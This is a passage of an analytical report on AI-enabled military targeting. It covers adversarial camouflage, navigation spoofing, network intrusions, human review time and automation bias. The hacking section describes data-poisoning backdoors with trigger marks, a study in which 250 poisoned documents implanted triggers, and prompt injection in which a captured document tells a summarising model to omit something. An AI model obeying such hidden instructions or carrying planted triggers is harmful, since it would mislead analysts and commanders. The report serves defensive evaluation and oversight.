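The ground patches worked best in computer tests but lost much of their effect outdoors, where small errors of placement and viewing angle matter more. The roof patches held up well at 40 metres, but their effect varied widely at 60. The paper credits its table of field results to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may be older than the paper. The measurements are confidence scores rather than counts of missed cars. A car whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 disappears if the software shows only objects scoring above 0.5, but stays visible if the cut-off is 0.2.

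In the digital test, a random pattern on the roof cut the detector's mAP from 56 to 20, and the specially designed one cut it to 6. So about 70% of the loss came from covering the roof with something unfamiliar. A tarpaulin might have much of the same effect without any knowledge of the network.

RAND's audio tests had similar results. Software that identified speakers was right 82% of the time on clean recordings. A sophisticated adversarial signal reduced its accuracy to 70%, but ordinary static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the recording quality reduced it to 32%.

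Much of this research is still far from battlefield use. A real-world test in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale model cars. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) reports that many patterns are conspicuous and hard to reproduce in real pigments and textiles, and proposes designs closer to normal camouflage. *VFACamou* (2026) presents wearable textures meant to fool both drone detectors and human observers. If such designs work outdoors, an attacker will be able to hide from software and people at the same time.

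RAND concluded that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. That still looks right for aircraft and satellites watching from far away. The conclusion is less certain for small drones that approach within tens of metres, and it doesn't apply to decoys, which the study left for future work.

### False positions and false identities

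A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of faint radio signals. Jamming drowns the signals in noise, and the receiver detects the loss. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeits, so the receiver calculates a false position with no sign that anything is wrong. Even if its image recognition works perfectly, a drone that looks for a fuel tank at the end of its route could then find one in the wrong country.

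Jamming the link between a drone and its operator is a separate problem from spoofing, because losing the link does not give the drone a false position. Scharre (2024) pointed out in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that most drones in Ukraine were still remotely piloted in 2024 and useless without that link.

On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones entered Latvia from Russian airspace and hit a fuel depot 40 kilometres from the border. They damaged four empty tanks and injured nobody, but Latvia's defence minister had to resign. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, blamed Russian electronic warfare for "deliberately diverting Ukrainian drones from their targets in Russia" (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*).

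The incursions continued. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that NATO scrambled jets on 11 November after at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace. By early December, Estonia had counted 39 drone entries on 12 days, and six drones had fallen on its territory, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026).

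It is unclear how many of these drones Russia spoofed. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, listed route-setting mistakes, technical errors and Russian air defences as possible causes. He had no confirmed explanation for one drone that reached Estonia on 11 November after crossing Lithuania and Latvia. Jamming alone can make a drone drift off course, and Ukraine has an interest in blaming Russia for damage to its allies. Sybiha's statement is therefore decent evidence that interference played a part in Latvia, but weaker evidence that Russia steered the drones there on purpose. The incursions were a small share of the flights. Herem said thousands of drones had attacked Russian targets near Estonia in that period. If the total was 4,000, 39 incursions would be about 1%.

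The most famous claim of capture by spoofing is disputed. In December 2011, Iran displayed an American RQ-170 stealth drone that looked largely intact. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that specialists had cut the drone's link and fed it false positions until it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction. Neither side has published data to settle the matter, so the case doesn't prove that spoofing can capture a military drone.

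Identification signals can also be false. Ships broadcast their name and position through a civilian system called AIS, which has no built-in way to verify the message. In June 2021, false AIS tracks placed the British destroyer HMS Defender close to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while webcams showed it in port in Odesa. A targeting system that accepted AIS data without checking it could mistake a warship for a fishing boat and ignore it, or make the opposite mistake and attack a fishing boat.

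Military aircraft identify each other with a coded challenge and reply, so an opponent needs the codes to pass as a friend. But a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply. Software that classifies any aircraft that doesn't reply as hostile could fire on its own side even without enemy deception.

### Defences and their limits

Using several types of sensor makes deception harder, because a printed patch that fools a camera will not fool a radar. The benefit depends on how the software combines the results. Zhang and colleagues examine the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car with a camera, radar and laser sensors killed a pedestrian. Two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. The software also changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded her tracked path each time.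 RAND recommends keeping a continuous record of each object whatever its current label. An opponent can still build a decoy that deceives two sensors at once, though it will cost more.

A navigation system can check satellite positions against its own motion sensors, or compare the ground below with a stored map. A sudden jump of several kilometres is easy to catch, but an error that grows slowly is harder because motion sensors also drift and map comparison is little use over open water. Special antennas can reduce interference, but both sides have access to them. Anokhin lists them among the reasons Russian drones now better withstand Ukrainian electronic warfare.

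Detectors resist deception better when they are trained on deceptive examples. Stein and colleagues used image-editing AI to add camouflage to some of their training pictures, which raised the detector's score on real camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9. Drawing plain black bars across the pictures instead raised it to 62.6. The camouflage training didn't lower the detector's score on bare vehicles, but it recovered less than half of the score lost to camouflage. In a RAND simulation of radar images, reflectors placed on vehicles cut a detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32, and retraining restored it to 56.

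In both studies, the developers knew what the deception looked like. In war, a successful disguise produces no alert, so developers may not know there is anything to train against. RAND also advises keeping the model and its training data secret. That is sensible, but in RAND's experiment an attacker who knew neither did nearly as much damage as one with a perfect copy of the model.

Human review helps most with errors that look absurd. David Danks, a philosopher who studies machine learning, observed in IEEE Spectrum that people easily recognise a turtle that software has labelled a rifle. But he warned that reviewers may have too much data or too little time, and that a sensor that processes images itself may not keep the original picture. Review also covers only what the software flags, so a reviewer would never see the Marine in the box. Good decoys fool people too, so a reviewer who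 looks at the same picture may repeat the software's error.

### What to ask to see

A reviewer should ask who has tried to deceive the system and how much freedom they had. The best testers, like the Marines on the seventh day, know roughly what the system does, are allowed to use anything they can find, and want to win. The test report should list every attempt, including the crude ones, because an enemy is likely to try cardboard and tarpaulins first.

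For camouflage and patterns, the reviewer needs results for the same vehicle when bare, under ordinary netting, with a random pattern and with a pattern designed to fool the network. Without the random pattern, nobody can tell whether the weakness is specific to the network or whether any cover would work as well. The results should come from outdoor tests at the distances and angles of real missions, and should include missed vehicles as well as drops in confidence.

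The reviewer should ask what share of decoys the system accepts as real and what share of real targets it dismisses as decoys. The test set should include decoys the developers have never seen.

Authorised testers on a closed range can feed false signals to navigation and identification systems and measure how far each system strays before it raises an alarm. The reviewer should then check what the system does next. A weapon that detects that its position estimate may be wrong should abort by default and go somewhere safe, and the definition of "safe" shouldn't depend on that estimate. When sensors give conflicting readings of a target, the operator should see the conflict and the original images rather than a single blended score.

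## Hacking and corrupted data

An intruder who gains access to an AI system or its training data can make it fail even when every sensor has a clear view, whereas a decoy fools a system that is working as designed. Most of the defence against intruders is ordinary computer security, but AI adds some weaknesses because models learn from examples, which can be corrupted, and language models can treat text they process as instructions.

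### From training data to the operator's screen

Information passes through a targeting system in roughly this order:

training data → model → suppliers' software and updates → incoming intelligence → network → operator's screen

| Point in the chain | Compromise | How it might show | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data poisoning: planted or altered examples | Accuracy falls in tests | The examples affect only rare inputs |
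| Model | Swapped or altered weights | The file differs from the stored copy | The fault was there when staff stored the copy |
| Software and updates | Malicious code from a supplier | The security signature is invalid | The supplier signed the code after the tampering |
| Incoming intelligence | Instructions hidden in text | A summary contradicts its sources | Nobody opens the sources |
| Network and data links | Copied, altered or blocked data | Feeds stop, or databases disagree | Copying leaves the original unchanged |
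| Operator's screen | Stolen login | Activity at odd hours | The intruder's actions look like the user's |

Even when staff notice a problem, they may not recognise it as an attack. If an intruder made a recognition model miss more vehicles whenever it snowed, for example, its users would probably attribute the errors to the weather. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, warns that foreign interference in complex AI systems is hard to distinguish from a malfunction. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that it is also hard to tell whether a language model's recommendation came from faulty data, deliberate direction or fabrication.

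### Intrusions in war

In the best-known wartime case, militants in Iraq used off-the-shelf software that cost about $26 to record unencrypted video from US drones, The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2009. American troops found the recordings on captured laptops. Officials had known about the weakness since the 1990s but assumed that local enemies couldn't exploit it. The militants could learn which places the drones were watching, while the operators' screens looked normal. Encrypting the video would have prevented this. Officials had no evidence that anyone had taken control of a drone.

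In 2016 the security company CrowdStrike reported that Russian hackers had circulated an infected copy of a phone app that Ukrainian gunners used to help aim howitzers. It described the malware as a spying tool that could reveal a phone's rough location. The app's developer and Ukraine's defence ministry disputed the report, and CrowdStrike later sharply reduced its estimate of how many howitzers Ukraine had lost.

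Hackers can stop even a targeting system with good models from working by blocking its network. About an hour before the full-scale invasion in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's military used. A targeting platform that depends on a distant data centre could lose its connection in the same way.

None of these attacks corrupted an AI model. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list data poisoning and hidden triggers among the failures that researchers have observed in experiments. No military case is known, but this is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a force might not notice that its model had been poisoned and would have good reason to keep quiet if it did.

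### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Training fits a network's weights to all its examples, including any that an enemy has planted. Suppose an enemy plants a few hundred pictures of launchers with a particular painted mark and labels each picture "truck". The network may learn to label any launcher with that mark a truck while still labelling other launchers correctly. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor and the mark its trigger. Some attackers alter the pictures but keep the correct labels, which makes the tampering harder to spot, according to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force.

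Researchers had often assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a large language model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document paired a trigger phrase with gibberish, so a successful attack would make the model write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

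The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The team used 300 test prompts to measure the rise in perplexity, a score that is higher for less predictable text. Text is noticeably damaged at a rise of 50, and the trigger caused a rise of more than 200. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

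The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the later round of training that adapts a model to particular tasks. In these experiments, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack remained about as effective when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. This result may be more relevant to an armed force that adapts a commercial model, because contractors often gather the fine-tuning data and an enemy could infiltrate those contractors.

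The study does not show that 250 documents could make a targeting model misidentify a friendly unit. An analyst who receives gibberish instead of a summary is unlikely to act on it. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. The team did not test whether triggers planted in the first round of training survive the safety training that commercial models later receive, and it calls earlier findings on this inconclusive. Rosen and Anderson-Samways are more worried and cite research suggesting that hidden behaviours can persist through standard safety measures.

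Propaganda published to skew the output of language models is the nearest thing to data poisoning outside the laboratory. Khlaaf's interviewer on Democracy Now! mentioned her warnings about Russian and Chinese operations that do this. Such material could bias a model's account of a conflict without any trigger.

### Why tests miss a trigger

The National Academies say testing can't fully rule out hidden triggers, because trying every possible trigger is "intractable". If a trigger could be any sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be a trillion possibilities. At 1,000 tests a second, checking them all would take about 32 years. A trigger could also be a painted mark of almost any shape, size or position. A poisoned model can still score well on ordinary test pictures, because those pictures don't contain the trigger.

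The National Academies therefore recommend making such attacks harder to carry out and monitoring the system's performance in use. Testers would plant their own trigger and check that the monitor detects the change. Monitoring should detect an attack that makes the model's overall performance collapse. But if a trigger hid three launchers in a week when the system examined 10,000 vehicles, average accuracy would barely change.

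Retraining a model gives an enemy another opportunity to corrupt its data. In 2022, US staff had models retrained overnight on pictures of Russian vehicles. The speed was an advantage, but an enemy who expects retraining can influence what the cameras record. Keeping training data apart from the operational network reduces this risk but slows updates, which the National Academies call an inherent trade-off.

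Ordinary break-ins are still the more likely danger. The National Academies found that much of the research on attacking AI assumes unrestricted access to the model, which normal protections should prevent. An intruder who got past those protections might not need a trigger, since changing one label in a target database could be enough. At Minab, a wrong label got through several reviews without any enemy involvement.

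### Instructions hidden in text

A language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text. Developers train models to treat the two differently, but this does not work reliably. A captured document could contain an instruction to leave a certain compound out of the summary, and the model might follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The instruction may be invisible to a person looking at the page.

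False information planted in a report misleads both people and software, but an analyst can compare it with other reports. An instruction hidden in a report can also change how the model handles all the others. If the model left something out as a result, its summary would still read normally, and the analyst would notice the omission only by opening the original reports.

Kai Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks in 2023 on commercial systems, including Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The harm depends heavily on what the model is allowed to do. A model that can only write summaries may mislead an analyst, but one that can edit a target list or send messages could carry out the enemy's instruction itself. Rewording the model's standing instructions may help, but removing permissions it doesn't need is more dependable.

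### Commanders and auditors in 2026

Lawrence (2026), in *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*, reports a September speech in which Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who leads the Pentagon's cyber defence command, said the military had postponed network maintenance for three decades. He said attackers can now use AI to chain together flaws that look insignificant on their own, so fixing only the critical ones is no longer enough. He was also wary of using AI agents to defend networks, because an agent that changed a setting nobody understood could cut off soldiers under fire.

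In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, rated six of 12 military systems survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. The systems were of many kinds, so the result is only indirect evidence about AI. Some testers were not allowed to attack certain networks or subsystems, so they may have missed further weaknesses. DOT&E also recommended checking the "software factories" where developers build and update military programs, as well as their supply chains. In May 2025, the defense secretary ordered the office to cut its workforce, according to the Government Accountability Office.

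Corrupted records are also harder to catch when data transfers lack interface controls, which check, for example, that the records a repository receives match those the source sent. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) examined these controls in Advana, a general Pentagon data repository. MeriTalk reports that 437 systems feed Advana and that several required controls were missing. The audit did not show that anyone had tampered with the data.

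There is less public information about Maven. The inspector general evaluated its integration at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in February, but the report is classified, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). The Pentagon still lacks effective ways to evaluate the cyber weaknesses of deployed military AI, and DARPA awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million to help develop them, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

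Responsibility for fixing those weaknesses is unsettled. The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves toward autonomous warfare* reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wants contracts that share the risk between government and companies. Caine said existing contracts suit fixed hardware better than software that needs continual security updates. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, has emphasized AI companies' duty to safeguard their models against exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). Either arrangement could work if the contract specifies who must fix a flaw and how quickly. The Pentagon has labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", but that does not settle who is responsible, because the label arose from a dispute over limits on use, not from evidence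 of tampering.

### Checks before and during use

Every training example needs a record of who collected it, with which sensor, who labelled it and who has changed it since. Spot checks can't replace this for language models. If the largest model in the poisoning study had learned from 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each, a random sample of 10,000 would have had about a 1% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones. Sampling is more useful for a set of 10,000 labelled pictures. If 250 were poisoned, a sample of 100 would include at least one about 92% of the time, though the inspector would still have to recognise it.

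Access rules should be written on the assumption that an intruder is already inside the system. Under this principle, called zero trust, every user, device and program must prove its identity and gets only the access it needs. DOT&E wrote in an earlier report that years of its assessments had confirmed the assumption of a breach. In a targeting system, a program that reads intercepts should not be able to edit targets, and two people should have to approve any change to the model or the list of protected sites. An authorised tester can use an ordinary account to try editing targets through that program and changing the model or list without a second approval, then check that the system blocks and records each attempt.

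Signing protects software updates from tampering on their way from the supplier. The supplier computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and the military's computers reject a file whose fingerprint or signature doesn't match. But a signature shows only who signed the file, so it can't reveal malicious code added before signing. In 2020, Russian intelligence added such code to SolarWinds' network-management software, and up to 18,000 customers installed the update. A force should inspect how suppliers build their software, test each update on an isolated network, and keep the previous version ready to restore.

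A trusted reference model can expose some faults that checking a signature can't. A separate team trains it on data of known origin, keeps it off the main network, and runs copies of live inputs through both models. Ordinary errors will cause many disagreements. If two models each tell launchers from trucks correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 18% of vehicles. Investigators should look for disagreements that share a feature, such as a marking or a district. The comparison helps little if both models learned from the same poisoned pictures.

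A force also needs a way to keep operating when it no longer trusts the system. This has become harder now that every US combatant command uses Maven, which has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Kunertova recommends rehearsed secondary systems for passing information. An exercise can test them by shutting down the main platform without warning and counting how many targets the staff can verify properly in a day. The backup needs its own dated copies of target files and lists of protected sites, because a continuously updated copy would pick up any corruption in the main system. If the staff can verify only 30 targets a day by hand, commanders must be prepared to limit strikes to that number.

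## Giving people enough time to check the machine

The number of targets a staff can verify matters even when the AI system is working normally, because commanders count on people to catch mistakes, such as an outdated label or a misread image, before they lead to a strike. US commanders say a person approves every target, but approval doesn't show that the person was able to find an error.

### What a real check requires

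A reviewer who sees only the software's summary can check little more than whether that summary is complete and consistent. A real check requires evidence that the software did not produce or select, such as a recent image, a public map or the original intelligence report.

Suppose a reviewer examining that evidence needs two minutes to open the latest image, three to compare it with an older one, four to search maps and business listings, and five to read the reports behind the entry. That is 14 minutes, not counting the time needed to consider who lives next door.

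The reviewer must also be able to refuse. If approving takes one click but refusing takes a written justification and a call to a general, tired people will approve more. A force should decide in advance whether to drop a target or go ahead with it if time runs out before anyone has checked it.

*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that in the US process staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. If one commander approved 1,000 targets in a 16-hour day, each target would get about 58 seconds. Commanders can delegate and approve whole lists, so the staff below them need the time to check each target.

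### Minutes per target

A simple formula gives the average time available:

minutes per target = reviewers × minutes on shift / targets

Twenty reviewers on 12-hour shifts have a total of 14,400 minutes. That is 14.4 minutes per target for 1,000 targets, and 2.9 minutes for 5,000. Meals, handovers and slow computers might take a quarter of the shift, which would cut those times to 10.8 and 2.2 minutes. Reviewers also have less time per target during a rush. If 400 targets arrive in two hours, the same 20 people have six minutes for each. To give 5,000 targets half an hour each, a force would need about 208 reviewers working the full 12 hours without breaks.

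The public figures for the 2026 campaign against Iran vary with the period they cover. The last column shows what each rate would mean for the same 20 reviewers.

| Reported figure | Period | Targets a day | Minutes per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 suggested by Maven (The Decoder) | First day | 1,000 | 14.4 |
| 2,000 struck (Pentagon declaration) | 96 hours | 500 | 28.8 |
| 5,500 struck (Central Command) | First 12 days | 458 | 31 |
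| 13,000 struck (White House) | First 38 days | 342 | 42 |

The first figure counts suggestions, while the others count strikes. Just Security reports the second, which comes from a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. The chief credited xAI's chatbot Grok with contributing to the work. If those 96 hours were the first four days and US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day, they averaged 333 a day over the other three, close to the rate for the whole campaign. So 1,000 on the first day is plausible, though these figures don't confirm it.

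Some of the targets struck on a given day may have been reviewed earlier. The Israeli military says the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war. If reviewers had properly checked 700 of the first day's 1,000 targets in advance, they would have had 48 minutes for each of the other 300. But three people familiar with US vetting told the Post that older targets, which probably included the Minab school, may not have been rechecked. Planners also added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war. The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets or how long they took, so outsiders can't calculate the actual time spent on each one.

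Official descriptions of the time saved are unclear. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that AI had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that synchronising targeting in Central Command's region now took hours instead of weeks. The first figure presumably refers to the software's work and the second to the process around it. Once the software needs only seconds, human review becomes the slowest step and the obvious place to save more time.

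### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the Airbus and killed all 290 people on board.

Crootof (2026) writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the ship's Aegis combat system mislabelled the airliner with the icon of an Iranian fighter, and that automation bias was a primary cause. But the official inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the ship's recorded data that Aegis had worked as designed. The system had tracked an aircraft climbing steadily at an airliner's speed and sending the kind of identification signal airliners use.

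The inquiry found that the false identification came from the crew. An operator reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had probably picked it up from another aircraft on the ground, because his equipment was still pointed at Bandar Abbas after the airliner had left. The F-14 identification spread over the ship's internal voice circuit. Crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although recordings show that it kept climbing. The inquiry called this "scenario fulfillment", an unconscious distortion of data to fit what people expected.

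Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, while he was also directing a gun battle. Nobody answered the ship's radio warnings. The several people who seemed to agree on the identification were all repeating one reading. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had followed the same aircraft and judged it not to be a threat.

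The Navy was investigating its own expensive new system, which is a reason for some caution, but the recordings are stronger evidence than the crew's memories. According to the inquiry, people disregarded correct data from a machine, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias. The display still contributed, because the large screens did not show altitude. To notice a climb, someone had to compare successive numbers on a small readout in the middle of a fight. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested improving how the system displayed such vital data when he reviewed the findings.

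### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Automation bias fits the Patriot cases better. Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies radar objects by comparing their speed, height and path with stored profiles. On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Its path matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that dives onto radars. A Patriot battery fired and killed both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams.

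The British board of inquiry found that the profile was too broad. It covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, when a narrower one based on the known Iraqi threat would have been less likely to match a Tornado. The battery had sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The board thought the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning in the cockpit. The battery didn't have the codes for a second identification mode. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could not easily see what other units saw.

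The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, believed a missile was coming at them, and followed their rules. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and covered little about false alarms. According to Small Wars Journal, the shootdown caused friction within the coalition that took months to resolve.

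On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had mistaken an aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, the launchers were on standby as a precaution after the loss of the Tornado. An officer who saw the supposed missile ordered them to "ready". The system was still in automatic firing mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

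The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It called for more operator control over major actions, better identification equipment and better sharing of the air picture between units. The board also pointed out how few missiles there were compared with friendly flights. During the campaign, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or about 4,500 for every missile. The two friendly aircraft it engaged were a tiny fraction of those sorties but 18% of its 11 engagements.

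### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can mean following a machine's bad advice or missing something because the machine raised no alarm. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can lead otherwise knowledgeable people into obvious errors. Their case studies include Army and Navy air defence.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest experiment on the subject in a military setting, testing 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an algorithm. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore leave users more gullible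 than no course, although the experiment compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not follow anyone through training.

The participants were ordinary adults, and no lives depended on their choices. Behavioural research on military personnel is still scarce. One of the few experiments, in May 2025, involved 236 West Point cadets, who are closer to the real users but have not yet worked shifts approving targets.

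Medicine offers better evidence on professionals. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with help from a language model. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% on average, against 85% for the doctors who received sound advice. The doctors had more than 12 minutes for each case, nearly as long as the 20 reviewers facing 1,000 targets, so time alone does not prevent people from being misled by a machine's errors.

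Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a machine's mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestions were right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced classified 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

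Reviewers also have more difficulty when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images for an object missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If 1% of a target list is wrong, a reviewer will confirm about 99 correct targets for each mistake, and may be less likely to notice the mistake. A more accurate system can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

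People can be overconfident even without a machine. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) examines more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials and finds widespread overconfidence. Adding a human therefore adds a second source of error as well as a check, and the value of that check depends on the human and the machine making different mistakes.

### When speed is worth the risk

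Speed matters most in defence. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h covers 30 kilometres in two minutes, and one at 3,000 km/h does so in 36 seconds. A ship's crew cannot spend 14 minutes on either. The Patriot batteries that killed three allied airmen were also protecting troops from real ballistic missiles, and a crew that waited to be certain would sometimes have fired too late.

In attack, the case for a shorter check is strongest when the target will soon move. Suppose an extra ten minutes of review lets 15 of 100 mobile launchers escape. Some of those will fire and kill people on the side that waited. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, accepts that AI helps to process data, speed up commanders' decisions and keep weapons working when jamming cuts their links. But it says current models are most dangerous, and human oversight is weakest, in those same conditions.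 Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Central Command, supports using AI to select targets because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people, Task & Purpose reports. His argument is about finding targets, and it is compatible with a slow check afterwards.

Critics argued the opposite before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives without legislative powers, on 16 September 2026. Witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice lists five witnesses, none representing the Pentagon (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*). They came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment,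 the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

Some witnesses' organisations had already taken positions. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the kill chain. Feldstein (2026), who testified for Carnegie, had written in May that the scale of AI-enabled conflict in Iran would test the limits of protecting civilians. A reader can accept the warning about approval without accepting a ban, since a force could also respond by hiring more reviewers or striking fewer targets.

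The warning is convincing at 5,000 targets a day, which language models have reportedly made possible. It is less convincing at 342 a day, when as few as 20 reviewers would have 42 minutes for each target. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, who fears that approval could become "a mere formality". The reported 20-second checks of Lavender's targets seem to be an example. The Pentagon could publish review times and refusal rates, which would do much to settle the dispute, as they would for Lavender.

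The trade-off between care and effectiveness may also be smaller than it looks, because a missile that hits the wrong building misses its intended target. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. As the rate of civilian harm in special operations missions fell, the rate of successful missions rose. Better intelligence could explain both changes, so this doesn't prove that slower checks make missions more successful.

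A force that sets separate rules for incoming missiles, moving launchers and buildings should say before the shooting starts which rule applies. General political commitments do not go into such detail. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports the November understanding between the American and Chinese presidents, which a 20-second human approval would satisfy.

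### Four ways to protect the check

A pacing limit sets a minimum time for each decision or a maximum number of targets for each shift. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defences. Five seconds may be enough to stop an obvious mistake, but not to look for a hidden one. Captain Will Rogers of the USS Vincennes had 220 seconds before he shot down an Iranian airliner that his crew had mistaken for a fighter.

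For target lists, a cap on volume would do more. If every target needs 20 minutes, 20 reviewers can handle 720 in a 12-hour shift, and the rest must wait. A timer that keeps the "approve" button grey for 20 minutes is easier to defeat, because the reviewer can spend the time on something else. The weak point of any cap is the waiver, which commanders will most want to use on the first day of a war, when the list is longest.

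Having two people check each target helps less if it cuts the time each of them has. If each reviewer misses 30% of errors and they work independently, both will miss only 9%. But with the same 20 people and 1,000 targets, each reviewer now has 7.2 minutes per target instead of 14.4. If the rush raises each person's misses to 50%, the pair will miss 25%, hardly better than one unhurried reviewer. The two reviewers may also not be independent. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews in a flight simulation were about as prone to automation bias as people working alone. The second reviewer should therefore not see the first one's verdict, and should preferably start from different evidence, because two people reading the same summary can repeat the same mistake, as the Vincennes crew did when they repeated one identification.

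Another option is to hide the machine's answer until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. The reviewer would see recent images of a site, without the label "naval facility", and record what it seems to be used for. At Minab, a reviewer would then have had to describe a walled-off building with its own entrances, which might have prompted a further search. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice in an experiment with 199 people. These methods reduced overreliance more than adding explanations did, but participants liked them less. Another drawback is that people who record their own answer first may agree with the AI less often even when it is right, as a 2022 study of veterinary radiologists by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found.

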